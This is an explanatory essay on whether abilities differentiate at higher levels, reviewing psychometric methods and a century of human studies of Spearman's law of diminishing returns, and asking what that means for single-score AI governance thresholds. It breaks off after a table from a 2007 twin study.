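# Whether AI capabilities differentiate at the frontier, and what that means for single-score governance thresholds

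## General factors, composite scores and thresholds

Governments and AI companies set extra requirements, such as safety tests, tighter security and reports to a regulator, for the most capable AI models. Many rules identify these models by a single number, such as the amount of computation used to train them or a composite score that combines results from many tests. Other rules look at each dangerous ability separately. Choosing between these approaches raises the question of whether a regulator can treat two models with the same overall score as equally dangerous.

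Two hypothetical models could both average 70 points over four tests, in biology, programming, mathematics and reading, if one scored 70 on every test and the other scored 94 in biology and 62 on the rest. A regulator worried about biological weapons has good reason to treat them differently, but can't tell them apart by their averages. How much this matters depends on how common such uneven models are, and on whether they are more common among the strongest models. Psychologists have studied nearly the same question about people for a century, and most of their tools also apply to AI models.

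### Correlations, factors and components

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 when the two rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations among all the tests in a set the positive manifold. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes it as among the most replicated findings in psychology.

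AI models' scores on different benchmarks, the field's standard tests, are also correlated. The research group Epoch AI compared models' results on many benchmarks and found a median correlation of .68 between benchmarks from different categories and .79 between benchmarks from the same category. Epoch combines the benchmarks into one composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because of these correlations.

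Spearman's explanation was that every test draws on one general factor, g, and on something specific to that test. In modern notation, a person's standardized score on a test is

score = λ × g + u

where λ is the test's loading, or how strongly the score depends on the factor, and u is the part that the test shares with no other. The square of the loading gives the share of the test's variance that g accounts for. The rest is unique variance, a mixture of specific skill and measurement error. A test with a loading of .8 owes 64% of its variance to g and 36% to everything else. If g is all that two tests have in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so loadings of .8 and .6 imply a correlation of .48.

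Real test batteries are rarely that simple. *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (Tucker-Drob, 2009) describes the layered model that replaced Spearman's, in which broad abilities such as memory, processing speed and reasoning sit between the general factor and individual tests. Two memory tests therefore correlate more than their g loadings alone would predict. Epoch AI's higher correlation within categories is consistent with this model, though the difference between .79 and .68 is modest.

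Principal component analysis is another common way to reduce many scores to one dimension. Its first component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across test-takers, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Krakauer (2026) applies the method to AI in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

Four tests are enough to show what the method measures. Standardize every score so that each test has a variance of 1 and the four together have a variance of 4. Suppose that every pair of tests correlates at the same positive r. No test then deserves more weight than another, and each gets a weight of ½. The variance of the weighted sum is a quarter of the sum of all sixteen entries in the correlation table, which holds four 1s (each test with itself) and twelve r's:

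(4 + 12r) / 4 = 1 + 3r

The first component's share of the total variance of 4 is (1 + 3r)/4. This is 62.5% when r is .5 and 76% when r is .68, Epoch AI's median across categories.

The first component's share of the variance is larger than g saturation, the share of the variation in test scores that the general factor accounts for. Even when r is 0, the first component's share is 25%, because any one of four unrelated tests carries a quarter of the variance. In the four-test example, every loading is the square root of r, so g saturation equals r. When r is 0.5, g saturation is therefore 50%, while the first component's share is 62.5%. The gap narrows as tests are added, since the component's share for K tests is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. A percentage from a study of five benchmarks is therefore not directly comparable with one from a study of twelve.

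A large first component does not explain why the scores move together. Krakauer separates a statistical g, which summarizes correlations, from a psychological g, a single capacity that would cause them, and the first can exist without the second. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reviews the sampling account, in which any two tests share some basic mental processes and this overlap alone makes their scores correlate. AI models' scores also correlate for more mundane reasons. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on its predecessors, so early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything. The models also learn from overlapping bodies of text, and laboratories optimize against benchmarks they know. A regulator can use a composite score without settling which of these explanations is right, but the answer affects how long the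 score will stay useful. If abilities rise together mainly because developers work on all of them at once, a developer with other priorities can improve some without the others.

### Ability differentiation

Ability differentiation is the hypothesis that g saturation falls as general ability rises. Spearman (1927) proposed it in *The Abilities of Man* as a law of diminishing returns. His most extreme example came from twelve tests that Abelson had given to two groups of children. The mean correlation between tests was .466 among 78 ordinary children and .782 among 22 children whom Spearman called "defective". Correcting for measurement error raised both figures. If all pairs of tests had correlated at the mean, the first component would have taken about 51% of the variance among the ordinary children and 80% in the other group. Spearman compared g to coal and the specific abilities to engines.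 Extra coal readily takes a ship from 15 knots to 20, but twice as much extra coal does not add another 5 knots. He argued that, similarly, further g adds less in able people, and their specific abilities matter more. He acknowledged that abler groups, such as university students, have usually been selected in some way, and that selection by itself lowers correlations. He doubted that this explained the whole effect, but he left the question open.

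### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Carried over to AI, the hypothesis shades into two others that sound much like it. The three claims are:

- Abilities correlate less among strong models than among weak ones.
- Strong models have more uneven profiles, so that their scores in single domains lie further from what the overall score predicts. The typical size of that distance is called residual scatter.
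- A composite score predicts danger less well among strong models.

Strictly speaking, only the claim about correlations is ability differentiation. The literature on people often conflates it with the claim about profiles. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, for instance, uses weaker correlations among people with high g to suggest that such people are more specialized, which may be true but requires a further inference.

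The correlation between two domains depends on how much models differ in general level as well as on how uneven their profiles are. Suppose a model's score in any domain equals its general level plus a deviation specific to that domain. If general levels vary across models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the deviations with a standard deviation of 5, two domains correlate at 10²/(10² + 5²), or .80. In a group of strong models whose general levels have a standard deviation of only 5, the correlation drops to 5²/(5² + 5²), or .50, although their profiles are as uneven as before. This drop comes entirely from range restriction, which is the loss of correlation in a group whose members are close together in ability. Conversely, if the strong models had general levels with a standard deviation of 20 and deviations with a standard deviation of 10, their profiles would be twice as uneven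 but the correlation would still be .80.

Whether weaker correlations make a composite score worse at predicting danger depends on what the danger consists of. If a model's dangerousness is the equally weighted sum of the tested abilities, their average predicts it perfectly, whether the abilities correlate at .8 or at .2. The danger might instead rest on one ability that the composite does not include. If that ability correlates at r with each of four tests, and the tests correlate at r with one another, its correlation with their average is 2r/√(1 + 3r). With Spearman's two means, this is .86 for r = .782 and .60 for r = .466, so the composite loses much of its predictive value as correlations weaken. Real dangers presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. Correlations may also weaken only among harmless abilities, while the dangerous ability stays as strongly correlated with the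 composite as before.

A correlation describes a group of models, but a regulator usually has to judge one. In the example of range restriction above, the correlation between general level and any single domain score falls from .89 to .71 when only the strong models are included, while the typical error in predicting a domain score from the general level stays at 5 points. A regulator who wants to know how wrong a prediction from the overall score might be for one model should care more about this error than about the correlation.

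Studies of students have tested whether differentiation weakens prediction. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* describes a potential implication of Spearman's law, that g should predict school achievement better among less able students, and broad abilities such as working memory should predict it better among more able ones. Results so far have not consistently supported this. In *SAT Predicts GPA Better for High Ability Subjects*, Coyle, Snyder and colleagues (2011) split young Americans into two groups by g score and compared how well the SAT, a college admission test, predicted college grades in each. The correlation was higher in the more able group, although the SAT's g loading was the same in both. If tests lost predictive power at higher levels of ability, the line relating test scores to grades should bend. Coyle (2015) tested for this in *Relations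 among General Intelligence (g), Aptitude Tests, and GPA*, using data on 1,950 people from the National Longitudinal Surveys of the United States and 160,670 from a College Board study. Curved terms added less than 1% to the explained variance on average.

Niileksela, Robbins and Hajovsky (2025), however, found in *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* that the relations between cognitive abilities and mathematics varied with general ability in two samples of schoolchildren, of 4,470 and 3,891. College grades and school mathematics are also very different from the ability to help with a cyberattack. The student data establish only that researchers need to measure separately how well a test predicts an outcome at high ability, because they cannot infer it from the correlations among tests.

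Even when a general factor predicts well overall, the rest of the profile can matter. Coyle's review *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* covers research on what remains of SAT and ACT scores (the ACT is a rival admission test) after removing g. The math remainder was associated with higher math ability on a separate set of tests (mean standardized coefficient .29) and lower verbal ability (−.32). Two students with equal g can therefore differ in math and verbal ability in ways that their remaining scores predict. Similarly, two AI models could have equal composite scores while one is reliably better at biology, which would matter to a regulator concerned with that domain.

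### What current rules use

Laws mostly rely on one number to decide who is covered, while company safety frameworks mostly test separate domains. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing describes the EU law as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities, but the law's first proxy for capability is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared early company frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The threats they covered included biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. In a later edition, METR counted twelve companies with published policies and identified thresholds for specific capabilities as a common element.

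The companies are also debating a single measure of their own. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is often expressed as perplexity and measures how well a model predicts unseen text. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sharing the company's own loss curve and offering to collaborate, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

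## How researchers test whether abilities separate at higher levels

Ability differentiation is awkward to test because researchers can't calculate the correlation between abilities from one person's set of scores. They need to measure how closely abilities move together at different levels of g. Molenaar (2018), in *On the Problem of Spurious Non-Linear Effects in Aggregated Scores*, sorts their attempts into two waves. In the first, researchers divided people into groups and compared the groups. In the second, they analyzed everyone together and estimated how the influence of g changes across levels of g.

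### Comparing high and low scorers

The oldest method requires only a table of test scores. The researcher ranks people by overall ability, splits the sample in two, often at the median, and computes the correlations between tests separately in each half. A lower average correlation in the upper half counts as differentiation. So does a first principal component that explains a smaller share of the variance in that half, which is nearly the same finding.

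*Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues, 2021) lists another sign of differentiation, which researchers can check without splitting the sample. If scores on the individual tests are symmetrically distributed, differentiation should make the g scores computed from them bunch together at the top and trail off at the bottom. Under differentiation, abilities are more tightly linked in weaker people, who tend to be weak at everything and so score far below the mean. A stronger person's best and worst results partly cancel, so fewer people score far above it.

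Researchers can also use groups that already exist, as Spearman did with his two groups of children. Detterman and Daniel (1989) compared people with intellectual disabilities to college students. They also divided the samples used to set norms for two Wechsler intelligence tests into five bands of ability. With five bands, unlike with two groups, researchers can see whether correlations fall steadily or only at one end of the scale.

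Cutting a sample changes the very correlations that the researcher wants to compare. Suppose that two tests correlate at .50 in the whole population, that scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and that the researcher splits people at the median of their combined score. The combined score has a variance of 3 in the population but only 1.09 within each half. The difference between a person's two scores still has a variance of 1. The correlation within each half is therefore

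(1.09 − 1) / (1.09 + 1) = .04

although nobody's abilities have changed. Among people chosen for having similar totals, those who did well on one test tend to have done worse on the other.

In this example the correlation falls equally in both halves, so comparing them is still fair. The comparison is no longer fair when scores are more spread out in one half, because range restriction can then produce the same pattern as differentiation. Suppose the researcher splits on one test, and its standard deviation is 0.8 among low scorers and 0.5 among high scorers, against 1 in the population. A second test that correlates with it at .50 overall would then correlate at .42 in the low group and .28 in the high group, even if the same straight line, with the same scatter around it, described everyone.

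Tucker-Drob describes how Deary and colleagues (1996) avoided the problem of unequal spread. From a parent sample of 10,500 schoolchildren aged 14 to 17, they drew low-ability and high-ability subsamples that differed in average ability but had similar spreads. They compared the first component's share of the variance in each. Several later teams adopted the method. It needs a large parent sample because researchers have to exclude many people to make the distributions match.

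A second safeguard is to split people on one test and then leave that test out of the analysis. Korneev and colleagues describe this as a variant of the traditional approach. If a third test correlates at .50 with each of the two tests in the example above, splitting people at its median leaves the correlation between those two at .41 instead of .04.

Splitting a sample into groups still has problems even with both safeguards. Tucker-Drob points out that the cut-off is arbitrary, and that the groups are based on observed scores, which measure ability with error, while the hypothesis is about the underlying ability itself. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling nonlinear moderation effects with local structural equation modelling (LSEM)*, add that splitting discards all the differences within each group and can hide a pattern that changes somewhere other than at the cut-off. Comparing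 the upper half of a sample with the lower half therefore can't establish what happens in the top few percent, which is the range that matters for questions about the frontier.

### Multi-group and mixture models

Confirmatory factor analysis allows a researcher to separate the spread of g within a group from the influence of g on each test. The researcher specifies in advance which tests depend on which factors, and then estimates the loadings and variances that best reproduce the observed covariances, which are correlations before standardization. With a single factor, the equations for tests A and B are

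covariance of A and B = λA × λB × φ

variance of A = λA² × φ + ψA

where φ is the variance of g in the group and ψA is the variance of what is unique to test A. Robitzsch (2023), in *Estimating Local Structural Equation Models*, gives the same model for any number of tests and factors as Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ, with a matrix in place of each quantity.

In the multi-group version, the researcher fits two models to all the ability groups at once, with larger groups counting for more. The first model forces the loadings to be equal in every group, and the second lets them differ. If the second model fits clearly better and the loadings are lower in the abler groups, the result counts as differentiation.

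Suppose two tests both have loadings of .8 on g and unique variances of .36. They correlate at .64 when the variance of g (φ) is 1, and at .47 in a group with half that variance. Researchers who compared only the correlations would see a large drop. With a multi-group model, they can attribute the drop to the lower φ and keep the loadings the same.

This fails when every loading in the abler group is lower by the same proportion, because the covariances then look exactly as they do when φ shrinks. Loadings of .57 with φ at 1 imply the same covariance as loadings of .8 with φ at .5. The researcher has to fix the scale of g in each group by convention, and which explanation appears in the results depends on that choice. The method is therefore best at detecting differentiation that affects some tests more than others. To detect a uniform decline in loadings, the researcher needs independent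 reason to believe that the groups are equally spread in g.

Psychologists mostly run such comparisons to check that a test measures the same thing in different groups. This property, called measurement invariance, requires equal loadings, among other things. Hartung, Doebler and colleagues (2018) explain in *Dedifferentiation and differentiation of intelligence in adults across age* that if a researcher defines differentiation as weaker correlations between broad abilities, invariance has to hold first, because otherwise the abilities being compared may not be the same. Under a stronger interpretation, changes in loadings and residual variances are themselves signs of differentiation.

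Statistical models with many free parameters can also fit the quirks of one sample. Nesselroade and Thompson (1995) guarded against this in a study of adult twins by analyzing one twin from each pair, then repeating the analysis on the other twins.

Factor mixture models, which Reynolds, Keith and Beretvas (2010) applied to differentiation, don't need a cut-off. The researcher assumes that the sample contains a set number of hidden groups, such as two, each with its own loadings and average level of g. The computer alternates between estimating each person's probability of belonging to each group and re-estimating the groups with those probabilities as weights, until the estimates stop changing. If the two groups are equally common and a person's scores are three times as likely under the first group's parameters, that person has a 75% probability of belonging to the first group. Differentiation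 would appear as a group with weaker g loadings and a higher average g. However, two overlapping bell curves can combine to look like a single lopsided one, so fitting a mixture model may produce two groups even when the population has no hidden groups.

### Nonlinear factor analysis

Tucker-Drob's objection to all comparisons of groups is that they fit straight lines to what is really a hypothesis about a curve. In a simulation with a single curved relation between the factor and a test, separate lines for high and low scorers had different slopes, as if the test worked differently in the two groups. One curve described everyone. Tucker-Drob therefore let the relation between g and each broad ability bend:

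ability = a + b₁ × age + b₂ × age² + λ₁ × g + λ₂ × g² + u

Here a is a constant, u is the part of the ability that the other terms don't explain, and g has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If λ₂ is 0, this is an ordinary factor model with an adjustment for age. If λ₂ is negative, each further step in g adds less to the ability, which counts as differentiation. A positive λ₂ would mean the opposite.

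Take an ability that follows the curve

score = 0.8g − 0.1g²

The curve's slope, the gain in score per unit of g, is 0.8 − 0.2g. This slope serves as the loading at each level of ability. If the unique variance is 0.36 everywhere, the share of variance that g accounts for around each level is slope² / (slope² + 0.36).

| Level of g | Expected score | Slope | Share due to g |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 74% |
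| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 64% |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 50% |
| +2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 31% |

A coefficient of −0.1 looks small beside a loading of 0.8, but it more than halves g saturation over three standard deviations.

The slope of the same equation reaches zero at g = +4, and beyond that point the equation makes the absurd prediction that more ability means lower scores. Tucker-Drob warns against extrapolating such curves past the range of the data, and Liu and colleagues note that these curves lack the upper and lower limits that many learning processes have. This is a problem for AI because the strongest models are always at the edge of the data, where a fitted parabola is least reliable.

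Tucker-Drob built the model in steps, starting with only linear loadings. The next version added the g² terms, and a parallel version instead let the loadings change with age. Later versions combined the two and then let differentiation vary with age. Each step added seven coefficients, one for each broad ability, and Tucker-Drob tested whether the fit improved by more than chance would explain. Because a positive λ₂ can improve the fit too, Tucker-Drob further required λ₂ to be negative and statistically significant at the 1% level for several abilities.

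Researchers include the age terms because abilities that grow over the same years will correlate in a mixed-age sample, even if nothing else links them. Release date poses a similar problem for AI models.

A curve also means little unless the scale has equal units, so that ten points represent the same amount of ability everywhere. Tucker-Drob used test scores based on the Rasch model, which places people and questions on one scale according to the probability of a correct answer. Anywhere on that scale, a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a person ten points above it has a 75% chance. Raw totals of correct answers don't have this property and can produce curves that come only from the scoring method.

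*Differentiation of cognitive abilities in the WAIS-IV at the item level* (2017) introduces another solution, which is to model the answer to each question instead of the totals. In Molenaar's simulations, an item-level model detected ability differentiation in 70% to 81% of the data sets that contained it, and reported it in 2% to 6% of those that did not. Molenaar noted that the method could not yet distinguish differentiation across g from differentiation across narrower abilities.

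Researchers also have to decide where g enters the model. In a higher-order model, g affects test scores only through the broad abilities. In a bifactor model, g acts on every test directly, and a separate factor for each domain captures what the tests in that domain still have in common. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, used a bifactor model with data from 17,979 American children who were tested up to seven times in mathematics, reading, science, working memory and cognitive flexibility. The researchers added g squared as a predictor of each of 34 test scores. As in Tucker-Drob's model, negative coefficients on the squared term counted as differentiation.

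Bardach and colleagues also multiplied g by each domain factor. A negative coefficient on this product means that skill in the domain makes less difference to the score among children with high g. They interpret this as evidence that domain skill can compensate for low general ability. It also means that domain skill contributes less variance at high g, which raises the share due to g and works against differentiation. In a model with both terms, the sign of the g² coefficient alone is therefore not enough to determine how g saturation changes.

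### Letting loadings and residuals change separately

Tucker-Drob's equation holds the unique variance constant at all levels of g. Moderated factor analysis relaxes this. Molenaar and three co-authors, in *Modeling differentiation of cognitive abilities within the higher-order factor model* (2010), argued that a changing role for g is only one of five ways in which differentiation can arise, and showed that moderated factor analysis can test them. In a simple version, the researcher writes

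loading = λ₀ + λ₁ × m

unique variance = ψ₀ + ψ₁ × m

where m is the moderator, such as age or an estimate of g. A negative λ₁ means that loadings fall as m rises, and a positive ψ₁ means that residuals grow. When m is g itself, multiplying the changing loading by g gives λ₀g + λ₁g², which is the curve from the nonlinear model. There are limits to what one data set can separate. A researcher can't, for instance, reliably estimate changing loadings and a skewed distribution of g at the same time.

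Falling loadings and growing unique variances both lower the correlations between tests, but they are different findings. Two tests that each have a loading of .8 and a unique variance of .36 correlate at .64. If the loadings fall to .6 among abler people and the unique variances stay the same, the correlation drops to .36/.72, or .50. If instead the loadings stay at .8 and the unique variances grow to .64, the correlation drops to .64/1.28, which is also .50.

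In the first case, the typical error in predicting a test score from g stays at 0.6, but each extra unit of g adds fewer points. In the second case, the error and the residual scatter grow from 0.6 to 0.8. Studies that report only mean correlations or the first component's share cannot distinguish the two cases.

Changes in g loadings and unique variances can also cancel out, so a researcher who looks only at the share of variance due to g can miss both. *Variations in cognitive abilities across the life course* reports an example from a large British survey, with age as the moderator. On number-sequence and subtraction tests, g loadings were substantially higher in older participants, but so were the unique variances, and the share of variance due to g was generally flat across ages.

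Estimates of how loadings and residuals change with g depend on whether the researcher estimates the two changes together or one at a time. Korneev and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with built-in differentiation, in which loadings fell and residuals grew with g. They then allowed changes in the loadings on the special-ability factors, in the residuals, or in both. For one of the four tests, the coefficients were −.031 for the loading and .028 for the residual when each changed alone, but −.061 and .070 when both changed together. Holding one constant roughly halved the estimated change in the other. Analyses of real data can have the same problem. Molenaar and co-authors applied both a traditional method and moderated factor analysis to one data set and concluded that results from the traditional method can mislead.

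Moderated factor analysis still requires the researcher to choose a formula for the change, here a straight line. Local structural equation models do not. The researcher chooses a series of focal points along the moderator and fits the same factor model at each one, giving most weight to the people closest to it. With the commonly used Gaussian weights, a person at x counts toward the focal point t by

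weight = exp(−(x − t)² / (2b²))

where b is the bandwidth. If the moderator is an IQ score and b is 5 points, a person exactly at the focal point has a weight of 1, a person 5 points away .61, and a person 10 points away .14. The output is a curve for each loading and each unique variance. A falling loading curve or a rising residual curve would suggest differentiation, and either may bend, level off or jump anywhere. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* recommends local models for this reason, because a split at an arbitrary point can mask a change in factor variance.

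Researchers choose a bandwidth, b, instead of a cut-off. A large b smooths away real changes, while a small one picks up noise. Robitzsch gives a rule from density estimation that sets b to 1.1 × N^(−1/5) times the moderator's standard deviation. For 10,000 people and a standard deviation of 15, that is 2.6 IQ points. Liu and colleagues use a factor of 2 instead of 1.1, which gives 4.8 points.

Range restriction recurs when the moderator is ability itself, because the people near a focal point are similar in ability by design. If ability is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 and b is 5, the weighted standard deviation is 4.7 at every focal point. The correlations are then too low by a comparable amount at every focal point, so the trend across focal points is still informative. If the distribution is skewed, the restriction varies between focal points and may produce some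 of the trend.

### How many people a test needs

Detecting a change in correlations takes much more data than detecting the correlations themselves. Bardach and colleagues cite a power analysis for nonlinear factor models in which a study needed at least 1,450 people to have a better than 80% chance of detecting ability differentiation, but only 250 for age differentiation. Ability differentiation is probably harder to detect partly because researchers can observe age directly, but have to estimate g from the same scores whose dependence on g they are testing.

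By the standard of 1,450 people, even large data sets can be too small once researchers divide them. Tucker-Drob had 6,273 people but analyzed schoolchildren (4,057), college students (779) and other adults (1,437) separately because each group was sampled differently. Only the schoolchildren meet this standard, though the other adults fall just short. In the first of two studies in *General Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities in Adolescence*, Breit, Brunner and Preckel (2020) applied nonlinear models to 7,127 American students. The number of people required depends on the strength of the effect and on the tests, so 1,450 does not apply to every study.

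Liu and colleagues report that researchers often treat 200 people as the minimum for fitting one structural equation model, so a multi-group model comparing ten narrow bands of ability would need at least 2,000. Simple comparisons of correlations also need large samples when the effect is small. For a single pair of tests, an 80% chance of detecting a drop from .50 to .40 at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,000 people in each group, while a drop from .70 to .40 requires only about 85. Averaging over many pairs of tests improves the precision, but by less than it would if each pair were given to different people.

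*Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a systematic review, recommends both studies that use several methods and meta-analyses that pool data from individual participants. For AI, each model takes the place of a participant, and several versions of one model add less information than the same number of unrelated models.

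## What a century of human studies found

Most researchers who have tested Spearman's idea agree with him that mental tests correlate less among abler people, but they disagree about how much less. Some estimate that a common factor explains two percentage points less of the variance among abler people, while others estimate more than twenty. Several found no reliable difference.

### Comparisons of low and high scorers

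Detterman and Daniel revived the question in 1989, after decades in which few psychologists had studied it. They divided people into five bands of ability. According to Tucker-Drob, the average correlation between Wechsler subtests fell from about .7 in the lowest band (equivalent to an IQ below 78) to about .4 in the highest (above 122). Detterman and Daniel also found stronger correlations among people with intellectual disabilities than among college students. Tucker-Drob's summary reverses this comparison, but the original article's title ends with "are highest for low IQ groups".

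Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, quote Detterman and Daniel's averages, uncorrected for measurement error. The bands for these averages are based on scores on one subtest, Information.

| Wechsler test | Lowest band | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children (WISC-R) | .42 | .29 | .26 | .21 | .22 |
| Adults (WAIS-R) | .56 | .37 | .30 | .25 | .26 |

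The correlations are lower than .7 and .4 throughout, presumably because .7 and .4 include the correction. Almost two-thirds of the decline on each test occurs between the lowest band and the next one up, and the top two bands hardly differ. In these data, differentiation mainly separates people of very low ability from everyone else, with little sign of a difference between the able and the gifted.

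In *Intelligence and the Differentiation Hypothesis*, Deary and colleagues (1996) grouped more than 10,500 Irish pupils by verbal, numerical or spatial ability. Each time, g explained more of the variance in the below-average group. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports that when pupils were split by verbal reasoning, the first component of the seven other tests explained 43.6% of the variance among low scorers and 36.2% among high scorers, a gap of 7.4 points. The other two splits produced gaps of 6.7 and 5.3 points. For the subsamples that Deary's team had matched for spread, Tucker-Drob gives a gap of only about 2 points. All of these gaps are far smaller than the nearly 30 points implied by Spearman's two groups of children.

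Other teams then compared low and high scorers on different test batteries. Abad, Colom and colleagues (2003) and Kane, Oakland and Brand (2006) used Deary's matching method, while Reynolds and Keith (2007) used confirmatory factor analysis. The table, based on Tucker-Drob's summary of their results, shows how much more of the variance a common factor explained in the low-ability group than in the high-ability group.

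| Study | People tested | Extra variance explained in the low group |
|---|---|---|
| Abad and colleagues | 3,430 university applicants | about 2 points |
| Abad and colleagues | 823 Spanish adults aged 20–54 | about 12 points |
| Reynolds and Keith | 2,375 people aged 6–18 | about 10 points |
| Kane and colleagues | 6,359 people aged 2–95 | 23 points (52% against 29%) |

The gap is smallest among university applicants, few of whom have very low ability. This fits the pattern in Detterman and Daniel's bands, but the percentages are only roughly comparable because the batteries also differ in length and content.

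### Curves across the whole range

Tucker-Drob studied a nationally representative sample of 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101. They took the Woodcock-Johnson III, a battery that measures seven broad abilities. Tucker-Drob analyzed schoolchildren, college students and other adults separately, estimating a curve that related each ability to g in each group, for a total of 21 curves. All 21 bent in the direction that differentiation predicts, 11 of them significantly at the 1% level. The share of variance due to g was about 20 to 45 percentage points lower at the 93rd percentile of g than at the 7th.

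The bend was much stronger in some abilities than in others. Knowledge and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had significant curves in all three groups, while long-term retrieval had none. Tucker-Drob's coefficients for adults of average age imply that g accounts for about 94% of the variance in knowledge at 1.5 standard deviations below the mean and about 7% at 1.5 above. For long-term retrieval, the same calculation gives 81% and 68%. The 7% figure is probably too low, since a parabola is least reliable near the ends of the data, but the contrast between the two abilities is large, and an average over all abilities would hide it.

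Tucker-Drob also repeated the analysis using only people whose overall scores were within one standard deviation of the mean, and found very similar patterns. This is the best evidence that differentiation extends beyond people of very low ability. It conflicts somewhat with the flat upper bands in Detterman and Daniel's data, and it doesn't cover the top few percent.

Two reviews cover the wider literature. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a hundred years. Both the mean correlation between tests and the g loadings fell as ability rose. The effect was nearly constant over the century, so it doesn't depend on the tests of one period. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* was more selective, including only studies judged methodologically sound. Its 51 studies, with 264,300 participants,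 also predominantly supported ability differentiation in children and adults, with effects large enough to matter in practice.

### The two large studies of 2025

Previous studies often covered narrow age ranges, which made it hard to tell whether differentiation changes over a lifetime. In *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan*, Breit, Brunner and colleagues (2025) fitted nonlinear factor models to the German norming samples for the Wechsler tests, 4,129 people in all, and pooled the results by meta-analysis. They found ability differentiation at every age, with particularly large effects in young adults.

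*Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (Petrova, 2026) describes the pattern in participants aged from two to nearly ninety. The effect was fairly stable through childhood, grew sharply from middle adolescence to the late twenties, and was more moderate later in life. The general factor itself also changed with age. It weakened from early childhood to the first school years, strengthened from about age eight into early adulthood, and weakened again from the thirties to about sixty, with hints of another strengthening in old age. All the participants were German, and the Wechsler tests leave out some abilities, such as auditory processing, so other populations and tests might show a different pattern.

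Bardach and colleagues followed 17,979 American children from kindergarten to fifth grade. Differentiation predicts negative coefficients on g squared. Of their 34 coefficients, 26 were negative, six did not differ significantly from zero and two were positive. Both positive ones came from the first wave, when the children had just entered kindergarten. Most were small, and the largest was −.164, on a card-sorting task in fourth grade.

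A small coefficient on g squared can still change the slope noticeably. In fourth-grade mathematics, the loading on g was .838 and the coefficient on g squared was −.128. For a child with average skill specific to mathematics, one more unit of g adds about 1.09 to the score at one standard deviation below the mean of g and 0.58 at one standard deviation above. In reading that year, the slopes were .87 and .81, so the relationship was nearly linear. The coefficients for reading were negative from the spring of kindergarten to second grade and then indistinguishable from zero, while those for mathematics remained negative, so no single answer on whether children's abilities differentiate fits both subjects.

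The interaction between g and skill in a particular domain was negative in 23 of the 34 estimates, positive in six and not significant in five. So in most domains, specific skill partly made up for low general ability. This offsets some of the fall in g saturation that the squared terms imply.

### Studies that found little or nothing

Fogarty and Stankov objected that most intelligence tests are too easy to rank able people properly. In their weightlifting analogy, a boost of energy helps a weak person lift a moderate weight but makes little difference to a strong one, whereas only the strong person benefits when the weight is very heavy. By the same reasoning, sufficiently hard tests should correlate better among able people.

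To test this, Fogarty and Stankov chose 25 boys with high scores (IQ equivalents above 112) and 20 with low scores (below 88) from a private school in Australia. The boys took four tests separately and then two at a time. In one double task, they searched for hidden figures while listening for a changed note in a sequence of tones. Fogarty and Stankov combined the scores into two composites and added an overall aptitude score as a third measure. Under the double-task condition, the first component of the three measures accounted for 67% of the variance in the high group and 37% in the low group, the opposite of Spearman's prediction. Three uncorrelated measures would give 33%, so the low group's scores were practically unrelated. The two double-task composites correlated at .44 in the high group and −.02 in the low group.

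Their second study used four tests of perceptual speed, which are easy for everyone and separate people only by how fast they work. The first component explained about 60% of the variance among 28 high scorers and 58% among 29 low scorers. Fogarty and Stankov concluded that tests correlate wherever they separate people well, and that no special law of ability is needed.

The groups were so small that the results are suggestive at best. The difference between .44 and −.02 was significant in a one-sided test, but the difference between the full correlation tables was not (p = .16). The second study could have detected only a very large difference. Still, there is reason to suspect that the low end of the scale drives the usual finding, since few if any participants in these studies had IQs below 80.

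Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, had far more data. They tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10, starting with 9,632 children, and randomly assigned one twin from each pair to sample A and the other to sample B. At each age, they split the children by their scores on the test with the highest g loading and computed the first component of the other three tests.

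| Age | Sample A, low group | Sample A, high group | Sample B, low group | Sample B, high group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.9% | 42.3% | 45.7% | 41.0% |
| 9 | 53.3% | 50.2% | 52.4% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 50.6% | 53.2% | 51.0% |

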